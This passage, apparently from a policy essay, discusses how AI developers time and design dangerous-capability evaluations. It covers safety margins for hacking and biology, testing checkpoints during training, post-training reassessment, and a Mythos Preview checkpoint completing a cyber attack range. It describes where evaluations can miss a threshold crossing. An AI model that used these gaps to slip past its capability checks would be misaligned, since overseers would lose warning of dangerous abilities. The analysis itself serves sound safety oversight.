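Setting a margin for each domain requires a record of past jumps in that domain. Hacking now has one, but it covers so few cases that a developer would be unwise to treat Mythos Preview's lead as the maximum. Biology lacks even a short record because so many of its tests are saturated. A wider margin is sensible when data are missing, and in biology that means keeping companies' existing precautionary safeguards in place for longer.

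Better test coverage would reduce the need for guesswork. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing new tests between capabilities just above the current level and much more severe dangers. Tests near the current level track steady progress, while tests for severe dangers limit how long a threshold crossing can go unnoticed if a model skips the levels in between. In most years every model fails the severe tests, so they look like a waste of money.

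Testing a model during training reduces the capability jump between tests. If a new model will use sixteen times its predecessor's effective compute, a test at the fourfold point splits that increase into two fourfold steps. The 2023 policy required such tests, but Anthropic warned that a partly trained model may perform worse than its compute suggests because it has not yet had its slow and expensive fine-tuning. Testers therefore have to fine-tune a temporary copy for each round. If they do this badly, the elicitation error grows and cancels part of the benefit.

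The timing of assessments also has to suit the way companies now train models. Anthropic's later definition of effective compute covers only pre-training, so a step like the one from GPT-4o to o1 would not meet its compute trigger. Google DeepMind addresses this problem more directly by checking versions of a model after each post-training run, sometimes with lighter versions of its early-warning tests, and repeating the full assessment if something important has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an attack range that the earlier one had failed, which shows why repeated checks matter.

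Frequent testing takes people away from other work, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that testing the final model before every release also delays the launch, which gives the company a reason to rush the tests. Running quick automated checks during training, and a full assessment only when they show a change, would avoid much of this work and delay. The checks need tests on which models can still score higher, and OpenAI had to retire two of its hacking tests within months.
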